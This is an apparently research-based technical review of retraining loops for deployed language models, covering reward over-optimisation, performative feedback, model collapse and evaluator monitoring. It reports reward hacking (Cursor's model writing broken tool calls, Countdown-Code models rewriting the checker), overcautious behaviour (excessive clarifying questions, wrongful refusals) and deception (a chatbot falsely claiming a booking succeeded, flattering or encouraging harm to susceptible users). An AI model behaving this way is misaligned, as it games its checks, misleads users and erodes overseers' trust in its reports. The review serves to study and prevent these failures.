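$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$$

Here d measures how far the policy has moved from the starting model. A higher α means that training brings more benefit per unit of distance, and a higher β means that the benefit wears off faster. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, the formula gives:

| Distance d | KL divergence | True reward |
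|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 | 7.4 | 1.36 (peak) |
| 5 | 25 | 0.98 |
| 7.4 | 55 | 0 |
| 10 | 100 | −1.51 |

The gain peaks where its slope, α − β − β log d, is zero, which here means log d = 1. At 2.7 times that distance, the gain has fallen to zero, and further training makes the model worse than it was at the start. Stopping early loses comparatively little of the gain. At d = 1, the policy already has about three-quarters of the maximum gain, with less than a seventh of the KL divergence it has at the peak.

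Larger reward models had a smaller β, so policies could train against them for longer. More preference data also helped, although reward models with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. A policy with 6 billion weights peaked at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion. The KL penalty had about the same effect as stopping training earlier.

Random noise in the evaluator can't explain the decline. If a score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, both normally distributed, the real share of any gain in score is

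$$\frac{\text{variance of quality}}{\text{variance of quality} + \text{variance of error}}$$

With equal variances, half of the gain is real. Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers that differ from those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were usually better in those data, the reward model may reward length itself, and the policy will then keep lengthening its answers after the extra length has stopped helping.

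Methods that don't use a reward model have the same problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods such as DPO, using GPT-4's preferences as a proxy for true quality. But the safe distance depends on the method, so a team can't apply the limit it finds for one method to another. Picking the best of eight answers, as in rejection sampling, gives a KL divergence of only 1.2, while reinforcement learning needs much more divergence for a similar improvement.

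The amount of preference data also limits how far training can usefully go. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a rule for this from a simplified model in which answers have independent, normally distributed quality. For M comparisons and a KL divergence of up to K,

$$\text{best possible gain} \propto \sqrt{\min(\log M,\ K)}$$

so once K passes roughly log M, more training brings no further benefit unless the team also collects more data. Going from 10,000 comparisons to 100,000 raises log M from 9.2 to 11.5, which increases the best possible gain by only about 12%. The rule fitted experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons closely. It assumes, however, that the team chose the pairs without knowing anything about their quality. A loop can instead collect comparisons on the answers its latest model gives, where the evaluator most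 needs correcting.

### Does retraining the evaluator help?

Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if a team divides the same total distance into k rounds and trains a new reward model for each. The final reward rises by

$$\beta d \log k$$

In the example above, a policy that travels a distance of 7.4 against one reward model ends up with no gain. If it covers the same distance in four rounds, with a new reward model each round, the formula gives a gain of 5.1. This assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up, and Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption. Four releases trained against an unchanged judge count as one round in this formula, however much time separates them.

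In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF in simulation. Their policy had 410 million weights, their reward models had 70 or 160 million, and a model with 7 billion weights supplied preferences in place of human raters. After one round, the policy's true score collapsed at high KL divergence and eventually became negative. When the policy restarted from the base model each round, its score stayed positive by the fourth round, even at high KL divergence. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained.

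Training each new reward model on the comparisons from every round so far worked best. Using only the latest comparisons, or a fixed-size sample from all rounds, gave smaller gains. Averaging the old and new reward models did no better than using the newest one alone, at least with the smallest models. Pooling all the comparisons takes more compute each round because the training set keeps growing.

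Restarting each round from the original base model was the most reliable choice, although it discards everything the policy has learned, good and bad. When each round instead continued from the previous policy, the policy over-optimised again in the second round and never recovered. Its answers had become less varied, so later training had fewer distinct answers to learn from. A comparable run that restarted from the base model improved in every round. Starting from a blend of old and new weights helped on average but did not fix the worst runs.

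The two main company loops differ in their starting point: Meta's starts from the original Llama 3.1 checkpoint, while Cursor's adjusts the weights of the model already in use. Cursor's approach is closer to the one that failed in the simulation, but its individual updates are probably much smaller, and the simulation used models that are tiny by current standards.

Fresh comparisons may also fail to correct the reward model, because the policy produces the answers that people compare. If the shop's model has come to write only long answers, people will choose between one long answer and another. Their choices can't teach the reward model that a short answer would have been better. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, describe a cycle in which a policy exploits the reward model's errors and the resulting data reinforce them.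 They propose scoring an answer y to a prompt x by

$$\tilde r(x,y) = r(x,y) + \langle \bar g,\ I(x,y)\rangle$$

The first term is the reward model's current score. In the second term, I(x,y) is the change in the reward model's weights if this answer were added to its training data, and $\bar g$ is the direction of weight change that would raise the policy's average reward. In the simplest version, where people give each answer a score, an overrated answer has a negative second term because training on its true score would lower the next reward model's scores. Ordinary training leaves out this effect and maximizes the full current score.

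In small tests, the cycle was most likely when the reward model was too simple to represent what people wanted. Adding the missing term as a penalty prevented the cycle, including in a test on a language model with 1 billion weights. Gauthier and colleagues assume that the reward model learns only from the current policy's answers. Pooling data, as Wolf and colleagues recommend, gives some protection because it keeps comparisons from before the policy changed. Their simulation also did better than a single round when it used only the latest data, so the cycle does not always occur.

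Meta's reward models also need regular retraining. Before retraining, they correctly predicted only 50% to 55% of the choices annotators later made while chatting with a character. Nie and colleagues attribute the low scores to shifts in the data or harder conversations. Users' interests may have changed along with the model, so these figures don't isolate the effect of training against the evaluator.

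### What went wrong with version 12?

Version 12 of Meta's character model is the clearest published case of over-optimisation in a live retraining loop. Before each release, the team used two reward models, one based on user traffic and one based on internal traffic, to compare the new version's replies with the previous version's. Successful versions usually won 50% to 65% of the user-traffic comparisons. Version 12 won 70.7% of them, but only 43.7% of the internal-traffic comparisons. In the A/B test, breadth barely changed (+0.05%) and depth fell by 2.9%.

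Nie and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had pushed the model towards replies that the reward model could not judge reliably. The two win rates came from offline tests, so the team could have taken their disagreement as a warning before any user saw the new version. Version 12 also used far more emojis than most versions, but emojis alone can't explain the failure, because version 11 had a similar increase and still raised breadth by 4.5% and depth by 18.2%.

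The team now treats an unusually high win rate as a warning. It keeps the rate below 65%, ideally at 60%, and looks for large gaps between the two reward models. Versions 13 to 15 stayed within the limit, and engagement rose again. But the team changed its annotation guidelines and training data at the same time, and it based the limit on a single failure, so the limit is best treated as a rule of thumb.

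A limit on the change in each release doesn't limit the total change. If five versions in a row each beat their predecessor 60% of the time under the same reward model, the preference formula implies that the fifth would beat the original about 88% of the time. Meta reduces this danger by updating its reward models between versions, but a service with a fixed judge could over-optimise while staying under the limit in every round.

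The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends testing a policy with something other than the reward model used to train it. Meta partly does this. It trains with one type of reward model, which scores each reply separately, and uses a second type, which compares two replies, to help evaluate the result. But both types learn from the same annotators' choices, so a preference those annotators share could bias both.

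### How did Cursor's model avoid bad rewards?

Cursor's loop had a flaw in the software that turns users' behaviour into rewards. Cursor's model, Composer, often needs to call tools, for instance to read a file or run a command. The company originally discarded examples in which the model had written the call incorrectly. According to Jackson and colleagues, Composer learned to write a broken call when it was likely to fail at the task, because a discarded example brought no negative reward.

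Suppose success earned 1 and failure −1. On a task with a 20% chance of success, a genuine attempt would have an expected reward of

$$0.2 \times 1 + 0.8 \times (-1) = -0.6$$

while a broken call would count as nothing. Discarding an example doesn't reward it directly. But when training makes failed attempts less likely, other outputs must become more likely, and broken calls were among them. Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data and giving them a negative reward.

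Composer also began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits. Part of its reward depended on the edits it made, so it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Asking is sometimes right when a request is vague, but the reward never discouraged asking too much, and the share of responses containing edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed and changed the reward until the share stabilised.

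Cursor's Tab model also receives no reward when it makes no suggestion, but Cursor wanted fewer unwelcome suggestions. Whether avoiding a task counts as hacking depends on what the service is for. If the shop's judge flags only false statements, its model could score perfectly by telling every customer to phone the store. To prevent this, the judge would need to flag unhelpful answers as well.

### Who notices when the model cheats?

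Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that live training gives a model more opportunities to hack its reward, but argue that hacks are also harder to get away with. A model that cheats in a simulation gets a higher score, whereas real users want their work done, so each attempted hack is effectively a bug report. The researchers add that if the reward truly captures what users want, raising it must produce a better model.

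That last statement is true, but reward hacking happens when the reward fails to capture what users want. Composer learned to make broken tool calls and ask excessive questions while working for real users, and their reactions didn't prevent either behaviour. Staff caught the excessive questions through monitoring. Jackson and colleagues don't say how the broken tool calls were discovered.

A weaker version of the claim is more convincing. Live use produces evidence that a simulation lacks, such as complaints and abandoned tasks, which staff can use to find faults. This works only for faults that users notice and dislike. Users may even reward a fault, such as ChatGPT's flattery, which Nie and colleagues compare with the bias in their own thumbs-up data.

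Meta claims more broadly that repeated improvement corrects itself. Nie and colleagues point to faults that rose and then fell over the 15 versions. On internal traffic, for example, the model wrongly refused more than 30% of harmless requests in versions 5 and 6, but about 20% by version 15. On user traffic, wrongful refusals fell from over 20% to under 5%. Emojis, which were frequent in versions 11 and 12, also became less common later.

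Staff helped make these corrections, and emoji use declined after they changed the instructions to annotators and the mix of training data. Nie and colleagues say that recovery depends on close monitoring and effective fixes, so the record is good evidence for a well-staffed loop but weak evidence for one that runs unattended. The recovery was also incomplete. In version 15, after the correction, the share of replies with emojis was still more than three times as high as in version 1 (238.5% higher). Meta considers the later level more appropriate, which may be true, but staff made that judgment and the loop could not have established it on its own.

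Staff can also correct only the faults they measure. Meta tracked a dozen characteristics of the replies, including emojis and wrongful refusals. A fault outside that list could have kept getting worse as long as engagement did not fall.

### Can one trick lead to others?

*Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan et al., 2026) introduces a test in which cheating is easy to detect. A model must combine several numbers to reach a target, such as making 24 from 4, 6 and 1. It writes its solution in one file, and a program in a second file checks it. The model can edit both files, so it can pass by solving the puzzle, changing the target or rewriting the checker to approve everything. Training rewards any pass, while the researchers separately check whether the model solved the original puzzle.

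Two of eight small open models learned to cheat through reinforcement learning alone, while the rest mostly got better at the puzzles. The researchers then trained models that had not cheated to imitate examples before reinforcement learning. OpenAI's o4-mini wrote the examples, and the researchers kept the 15,599 that passed the checker. Fewer than 200 of these (about 1.2%) had passed by cheating.

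The examples were enough to change the outcome for several models. Qwen2.5-7B began reinforcement learning with almost no cheating and ended up cheating on 96% of puzzles. The examples also seem to have taught it to cheat by disabling the checker, which it nearly always did. A smaller model that had learned to cheat without examples changed the target number instead. However, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights hardly cheated at all, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

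In another experiment, Khalifa and colleagues kept the number of examples at 2,000 and varied the share that showed cheating. With 5%, one model with 3 billion weights levelled off at cheating about 19% of the time. With 10% or 20%, it cheated roughly half the time. Another model reached about 80% in every case, but took longer when fewer examples showed cheating.

A retraining loop can pick up bad examples in the same way if it treats unflagged answers as good ones to imitate. The invented service has 93,500 unflagged answers a day, of which 400 (about 0.4%) are bad. Most of these would be ordinary, unrelated mistakes. But if one trick reliably earned high scores, rejection sampling would favour it, and its share of the training data could be much larger than its share of the traffic.

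Models that learned to cheat on the puzzles also cheated on other programming tests, either by copying the expected results from the visible tests into the code or by returning a fixed value that would pass them. An AI monitor identified these cases, so the exact rates depend on its accuracy. Still, a service that finds one trick has reason to check for related ones, even in parts of the product where nobody has reported a problem.

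There is less evidence that reward hacking makes a model behave badly in general. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) examined versions of GPT-4o that had learned to hack rewards on coding tasks. On the main test of harmful behaviour outside coding, they scored 0%, the same as the original model. However, an internal pattern of activity that the researchers call the "toxic persona" was stronger than in the original, though weaker than in models trained on bad advice or insecure code. Artificially strengthening this pattern in GPT-4o raised its scores on two of three tests of deception. The main test may therefore have missed a subtler effect, but a stronger internal pattern is not itself evidence that users would see worse behaviour.

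Asking for the bad behaviour during training can limit the damage. *Inoculation Prompting* (2025) added an instruction to cheat to the training prompts and left it out when testing the model. This probably works because the model learns to cheat when told to, instead of by default. It can still learn useful skills from the same examples, such as correct programming syntax.

The method worked well on a model with 7 billion weights. Even when every training example was a hack, two of four such instructions left the model better at writing correct solutions than it had been before training. When half the examples were correct, all four did. Instructions unrelated to cheating worked much less well, so the instruction has to match the fault. These tests trained the model by imitation, using hacks the researchers already knew about. Cursor could have written an instruction about broken tool calls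 only after someone had discovered them, and by then it could also have corrected the reward.

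## How do the model's own outputs change the users and data it learns from?

A retraining loop can go wrong even if its evaluator makes no mistakes, because the model's answers affect the conversations it later learns from. Suppose the shop's model starts telling customers that returns are easy. More people order shoes in two sizes and send one pair back, so the next round's data contain more questions about returns, including some that nobody asked before. The next model may also learn from the current model's replies, which make up half of every conversation.

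### When does repeated retraining settle down?

In *Performative Prediction* (2020), Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues study predictions that change the outcomes they predict. If a bank expects a customer to default on a loan, it charges her more interest, which makes default more likely. The bank then trains its next model on the outcome.

Let θ stand for the model's weights, D(θ) for the data that people produce while the service uses those weights, and ℓ for the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. Each round finds the weights that best fit the data produced under the current ones:

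$$\theta_{t+1} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta_t)}\,\ell(z;\theta)$$

A model is performatively stable if another round returns the same model. Whether retraining gets there depends on how strongly people react and on the shape of the loss. The sensitivity ε is the most that the data can shift per unit of change in the weights. The curvature γ measures how sharply the loss rises as the weights move away from the best fit, and β limits how fast the slope of the loss changes when the weights or the data change. Perdomo and colleagues prove that each round multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most εβ/γ, so retraining converges if

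$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

With a sharply curved loss, a small shift in the data moves the best weights only a little.

The simplest case has one number. Suppose the shop forecasts sales of a new shoe, in thousands, and prints the forecast on the product page. A higher forecast makes the shoe look popular, so sales come to 1 + εθ, where θ is the forecast. If the loss is the squared error, the best forecast for the next round is whatever sold in this one:

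$$\theta_{\text{next}} = 1 + \varepsilon\theta$$

Here β equals γ, so the limit is ε = 1. Starting from a forecast of zero:

| Sensitivity | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 1.75 | 1.875 | Settles at 2 |
| ε = 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Grows without limit |
| ε = 1.2 | 1 | 2.2 | 3.64 | 5.37 | Grows without limit |

At 0.5, the gap to the stable forecast halves each round. At 1.2, the only stable forecast is −5, which is impossible for sales, and the gap grows by 20% each round.

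Retraining can fail in a different way when people react suddenly to the model's outputs. Suppose customers see the model's forecast of whether the returns desk will be busy. If it predicts a quiet day, everyone comes and the desk is busy. The next version learns from that and predicts a busy day, so nobody comes, and the forecasts alternate forever. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, avoid this by choosing at random among all the versions so far. This mixture is stable however people react, provided the versions together do about as well as the best single model would have done on the same data. Training on all past data instead of only the latest can achieve this. At the returns desk, the predicted chance of a busy day would settle near 50%. However, a service using such a mixture has to keep its old checkpoints running.

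A stable model can also be far from the one with the lowest loss, as *Outside the Echo Chamber* (Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic, 2021) points out. In an example from Perdomo and colleagues, a higher forecast makes an event more likely. With one choice of constants, the stable model predicts 75% and the event happens 75% of the time. The model with the lowest loss predicts 83%, and the event happens 77% of the time. Its probability is less accurate, but its loss is lower because it has made people easier to predict. The loss doesn't measure whether those people are better off.

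### Why the theorem doesn't cover chatbots

Language models violate several of the theorem's assumptions. A neural network's loss does not have a single lowest point because, for example, swapping two of the network's internal units changes the weights but not the answers. Perdomo and colleagues show that without strong curvature in the loss, retraining can fail to converge even if people react very weakly to the model.

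The theorem also assumes that a model produces the same data whenever the service deploys it. But people remember what a chatbot told them last month, and some stop using it. Farina and Perdomo extend their result to reactions that depend on every model deployed so far. The extension requires a level of performance that standard algorithms can guarantee only for losses simpler than a neural network's. The theorem is also about fitting outcomes, whereas reinforcement learning trains a model to raise an evaluator's score.

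A loop that breaks these assumptions may still stabilize, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it. None of the four companies reports a measurement of ε, so it is hard to tell how close any of them is to the limit. In practice, a loop is safer when its data depend less on the model's latest release. Reactions to the model, such as a thumbs up, depend directly on that release.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

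On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million users a week. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, pleasing users at the expense of honesty or good judgement. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how a model update increased sycophancy. OpenAI normally trains updates using reinforcement learning with several rewards for qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety. For this update, it added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

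A small example shows how an extra reward can do this. Suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while the thumbs reward gives them 0.4 and 0.9. If w is the weight on thumbs, the totals are

$$\text{honest} = 0.8 + 0.4w, \qquad \text{flattering} = 0.6 + 0.9w$$

and flattery wins as soon as w exceeds 0.4. The main reward still prefers honesty, but it no longer decides the outcome. OpenAI has not published its weights, and it calls its explanation an early assessment. Its first account, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, put the blame more simply on too much attention to short-term feedback. Neither account reports a training run without the thumbs reward, so the size of its contribution is unknown.

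Before release, offline tests generally looked good, and the small group of users in the A/B test seemed to like the new model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, though they were more worried about tone and style than about sycophancy. No test in the release process measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update despite the testers' concerns because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

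The A/B test was a weak check on this fault because it relied on thumbs up, thumbs down and users' preferences, which were close to the signal that training had just raised. Cursor's A/B test was weak for the same reason.

OpenAI finished the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was not behaving as intended, and that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model reads before each conversation, to reduce the harm. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI also observed that people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. The same flattering reply can do more harm in those conversations, and the tests did not reflect this change in use.

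People combined the changes and approved the release, so this was not an automatic loop. An automatic loop with the same rewards and tests would have been even less likely to stop the update, because the only warning came from people.

### Why approval favours agreement

*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) gives a theoretical account of the problem. If people tend to prefer answers that match their own views, a reward model can learn that agreement is good in itself, and stronger training then amplifies it. The standard formula for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty shows how quickly. Training multiplies the odds of one answer over another by

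$$e^{\,\text{reward gap}/b}$$

where b is the weight of the penalty. Suppose the model flatters 10% of the time and flattery has a reward advantage of 0.2. With b at 0.1, training raises flattery to 45%. Halving the penalty raises it to 86%, although the reward advantage hasn't changed. The paper proposes choosing the policy closest to the usual result that is no more sycophantic than the original model. A team would still need a reliable measure of sycophancy to do this.

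Meta tested approval as a reward on real users of its Meta AI chatbot. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would receive a "love" reaction, a heart that users can add to a message. Only about 0.1% of replies received one, so the team raised the share to 10% in a training set of a million examples. They then trained three versions of a model with 70 billion weights, each with the same rewards for helpfulness and safety but a different weight on love:

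| Version | Weight on love | Change in love reactions in the A/B test |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0 | None |
| Moderate | 0.1 | +9.7% |
| Aggressive | 0.3 | +28% |

Each version answered at least a million prompts. At a base rate of 0.1%, the baseline would have received roughly 1,000 reactions, so a 28% rise is far larger than chance would explain, while a 9.7% rise is closer to what chance could produce. But the reactions remained very rare. In a service that gives 100,000 answers a day, a 28% rise would increase them from about 100 to 128 a day, while the change in style would affect every answer.

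The most visible change was a more positive, "bubbly" tone. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and with too much training the model began to add closing lines that invite hearts, such as "Bye! Sending Love!" Helpfulness and safety scores fell in both trained versions, and helpfulness fell further in the aggressive one, so the 28% gain came with other losses. Han and colleagues prefer the moderate version. The love reward also tended to penalise proper refusals, since people rarely send a heart after a refusal.

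Before this training, the reward model seemed to be an excellent test. Across ten earlier models, its average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in love reactions in live use. But none of those models had trained directly on love reactions. Closing lines that attract them become common only once a model trains for them, so a high correlation beforehand can't establish that the score will stay reliable afterwards. Han and colleagues recommend using the score alongside other checks.

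### When only a few users reward bad behaviour

An average approval rate can also hide what happens to a small group of users. Williams, Carroll and colleagues trained chatbots over repeated rounds on thumbs up and thumbs down from users simulated by other language models (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They started from a model with 8 billion weights that had already received safety training.

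When every simulated user rewarded the bad behaviour, the model learned it within a few rounds. In one task, the model had to book a trip with a tool that always failed, and the user couldn't see the error. Admitting the failure usually earned a thumbs down, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of travelling. In therapy-like conversations, it learned to encourage violence or drug use if the user wanted approval for it.

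The researchers then made only 2% of the therapy users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to give those users harmful encouragement while behaving properly with nearly everyone else. It identified them from descriptions of their character in the prompt, such as a tendency to depend on the chatbot. The result held even when the descriptions did not call these users gullible.

Suppose a harmful reply earns +1 from the susceptible 2% and −1 from everyone else. If the model can't tell users apart, encouraging everybody has an average reward of

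$$0.02 \times 1 + 0.98 \times (-1) = -0.96$$

so training discourages it. If the prompt reveals who is susceptible, the model can collect the +1 without ever paying the −1. Features that let a chatbot remember its users can supply such clues.

The obvious remedies worked only partly. Mixing in ordinary safety examples had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when they made up as much as 75% of the data, though the model's scores on standard safety benchmarks improved. Using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking task it led the model to switch from lying about success to discouraging the trip, which is harder to detect. Scores on sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks often did not change after training on user feedback, and they stayed the same when only 2% of users were susceptible.

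These experiments show that the failure can happen, but they don't measure how often it does. Williams and colleagues designed the simulated users to reward particular harms, and they acknowledge that one of the four tasks was unrealistic. The models are also old and small, although the same behaviour appeared in a model with 27 billion weights. A 2024 study by Wen and colleagues used human evaluators and found that training on their approval could teach a model to mislead them about whether its answers were correct.

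Later work studies models that can't see which users want approval. In theory, training such a model produces a compromise based on the average user, but *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) points out that the theory leaves open what this compromise looks like in practice. The model might endorse everybody more readily, or it might get worse at distinguishing people who are at fault from people who aren't. The paper trains a model only for user satisfaction, on a mixed population, and measures the two effects separately. As its title implies, users who never asked for validation may receive it too.

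Approval, like Meta's measure of depth, can also rise because dissatisfied users leave. If a flattering update drives away 10 of the 40 users who dislike flattery and none of the 60 who like it, the share who like it rises from 60% to 67%. The next round of training uses feedback from the users who stayed, so it rewards flattery slightly more.

### Learning from its own text

A model can also get worse by learning from text that earlier versions generated. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues called this model collapse in a 2024 paper in *Nature*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia articles, then trained each successor on text from the one before. Rare material disappeared first, and the output gradually became nonsense. In the ninth generation, a prompt about medieval church towers produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours.

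Rare material disappears because each generation of the model is trained on only a sample of the previous generation's output. If one answer in 100,000 mentions the warranty on orthopaedic shoes, a day's sample of 100,000 answers has a 37% chance of not mentioning it. A model trained only on that sample may then stop mentioning the warranty, and no later sample of its own text will restore it.

Errors also add up. Suppose each generation estimates an average from n samples of its predecessor's output, and a single estimate has an error variance of σ²/n. After t generations, the variance is t times as large:

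$$\text{replacing the data: } \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\times t$$

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied in 2024 that people rarely throw the old data away. If each generation instead adds n new samples to everything collected so far, its own error counts for less and less, and the variance becomes

$$\text{keeping the data: } \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\left(1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots + \frac{1}{t^2}\right) < 1.65\,\frac{\sigma^2}{n}$$

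After 100 generations, the variance is 100 times the original if new data replaces the old, but less than 1.65 times if the old data is kept. Gerstgrasser and colleagues proved the same kind of limit for a simple regression model and also avoided collapse in experiments with small language models and image models. Shumailov and colleagues had themselves found only minor damage when they kept 10% of the original data.

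By 2025, researchers were debating what counts as model collapse. *Strong Model Collapse* (2025) showed that, in a regression model, even a small fixed share of synthetic data can stop extra data from improving results. *Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) argued that researchers were using several incompatible definitions of collapse, and that the most alarming predictions relied on unrealistic conditions such as discarding all real data. These claims are compatible because training on synthetic data may improve a model less than human text would have, without making it drastically worse.

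In a retraining loop, unlike in these experiments, an evaluator selects the training text. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) found that selection can bring early gains, but that over many rounds the model moves towards whatever the verifier rates highly. For the shop, a good judge could therefore prevent the drift into nonsense but still pass its mistakes on to the model.

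Meta's character loop is partly protected against collapse because every version starts from the same Llama checkpoint and learns partly from Llama's original data and from replies that annotators have rewritten. Users also keep writing their own half of each conversation. Full collapse therefore seems unlikely, but variety could still gradually decline.

### Style that spreads through the conversation

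The next model can pick up its predecessor's style even without being trained to imitate its answers, because reinforcement learning prompts include earlier turns of a conversation, many of which the deployed model wrote. Nie and colleagues say this copying is why emoji use more than doubled in Meta's emoji test, even though emojis were hidden from the reward model.

Copying alone doesn't explain the rise, because the team used fixed conversation histories, so the prompts weren't gaining emojis as training went on. Training must have made the copying stronger, or else the reward model favoured a cheerful tone that tends to come with emojis. A comparison run with emojis removed from the histories would have helped to separate the two explanations, but the team doesn't report one.

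In a live service, the conversation histories would change too. Replies with more emojis become part of later conversations, which supply the next round's prompts. If every round multiplied the average by 2.4, as this test did, it would rise from 0.2 emojis per reply to nearly 2.8 in three rounds. There is no evidence that the factor would stay that high, but correcting the reward model alone would not stop the growth.

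The same process may spread stock phrases and formatting faults. Meta's model overused "OMG" (4.1%), "LOL" (3.3%) and "mind blown" (3.2%), and 37% of its formatting was broken or unfinished. The team now runs a linter, a program that checks text against fixed rules, on both the examples the model imitates and the prompts used for reinforcement learning. This cut repetitive phrases in live traffic by 60%. To keep the reward model from learning the same habits, the team also filters out pairs of replies that differ too much in length or number of emojis.

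## What does a separate service that watches the evaluator add?

An evaluator's verdicts can't reveal its mistakes, so a service can appear to improve while its model exploits them. An evaluator monitor checks for these mistakes using evidence from outside the evaluator, such as human judgements, stored answers with agreed grades, or a second evaluator's scores.

The monitor reads the evaluator's scores, the reasons it gives and a sample of the answers it scored. The sample has to include answers that the evaluator passed, because a team that reads only flagged answers will find false flags but miss the 400 bad answers a day that the evaluator didn't flag.

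A judge's reasons matter because it can reach the right verdict by accident. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitored judge at Netflix that checks short texts explaining why a film or series might suit a viewer. When the judge rejects a text, its reason becomes the instruction for the next draft, so a wrong reason leads to a wrong repair. Netflix therefore uses another LLM to compare the judge's reasons with those of human raters. On 300 pairs of reasons, this LLM agreed with people 98.6% of the time about whether the two reasons in each pair matched. The paper doesn't report how many pairs matched, and if nearly all did, an LLM that always answered "match" would also have scored well.

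### What can the monitor do about a fault?

A monitor can pause the trigger, quarantine data or call for recalibration. Pausing is the safest of these to automate. Users keep the current checkpoint while the trigger is off, so a false alarm only delays retraining. OpenAI has a similar default for monitoring models in training, though that monitoring watches what the models do, not how a grader scores them. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), staff should pause the affected activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. The monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

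The pause also has to work when the retraining software is faulty. *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that OpenAI can stop a research job from producing more output within 35 seconds of an order. The control is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so it doesn't depend on each job having its own off switch.

Quarantine keeps suspect data out of training. Suppose a vendor's update to the shop's judge raises its false-flag rate from 5% to 7%, and the monitor detects this six days later. The judge will have produced about 51,000 flags by then. The team can set them aside only if each flag is labeled with the judge version that produced it, and it also needs to know which checkpoints have already trained on them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (2026), a set of guidelines for large reinforcement-learning runs, includes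 a similar requirement that developers should be able to trace everything a misaligned model was later used for, including generating data and grading, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* (2026).

Recalibration changes the evaluator, so it needs more caution. At Netflix, an LLM rewrites the judge's rubric after reading the judge's wrong verdicts and cases in which the judge and the raters rejected a text for different reasons. A person must approve the new rubric, and the old one stays available. On two of three criteria, adding the cases with different reasons improved the judge's ability to reject bad texts more than using wrong verdicts alone did. On one of these criteria, the judge also rejected more good texts. On the other, rewriting from wrong verdicts alone had made the rubric worse every time. On the third criterion, the two methods did about equally well because the original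 rubric was already so good.

### Four checks

The easiest check to run compares the current distribution of scores with one from an earlier period when the evaluator worked well. It can reveal a fault that doesn't change the flag rate. Suppose the shop's judge scores answers from 1 to 10 and flags anything below 5. After an update, it gives 8 to nearly every answer that used to get 7, 8 or 9. The flag rate stays at 6.5%, but in many groups all the answers now have the same score, so those groups give GRPO no training signal.

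A shift in scores doesn't show what caused it, because users may have begun to ask different questions. Kong and colleagues treat a lasting fall in the share of texts that pass at the first attempt as a sign that the writing model has got worse, not that the judge has drifted. They had found that a weak writing model passes less often, but a stricter judge would also lower the pass rate.

In a human audit, people judge recent answers, and the team compares their verdicts with the evaluator's. Audits can catch any fault that people notice, including kinds of failure that didn't exist when the team last calibrated the evaluator. Netflix audits about 300 texts a week and gives extra weight to newly added titles. Each sample includes texts that passed at once, texts that passed after revision and texts that never passed. At least three people rate each text, and the majority decides the label.

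The monitor then measures how often the judge and each rater match the majority. It raises an alert if the judge falls more than two standard deviations below the average rater. If three raters match the majority on 95%, 92% and 89% of texts, the average is 92%, the standard deviation is 3 points and the limit is 86%. In a week with harder texts, the raters might match on 92%, 86% and 80%, which lowers the limit to 74%. This helps avoid alerts caused by texts that people also find difficult, but careless rating would also lower the limit.

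The judge stayed within its limits throughout a five-week trial, so the automatic re-tuning never ran. The trial therefore gives little evidence of how well the monitor would detect a real fault. The weekly reading still revealed problems that the agreement scores didn't show. For example, the judge accepted comparisons between stand-up specials that shared a few tags but came from very different cultural settings. Other texts met every criterion and still read oddly. When a problem recurs, Netflix revises the guidelines, which changes the standard for both the raters and the judge.

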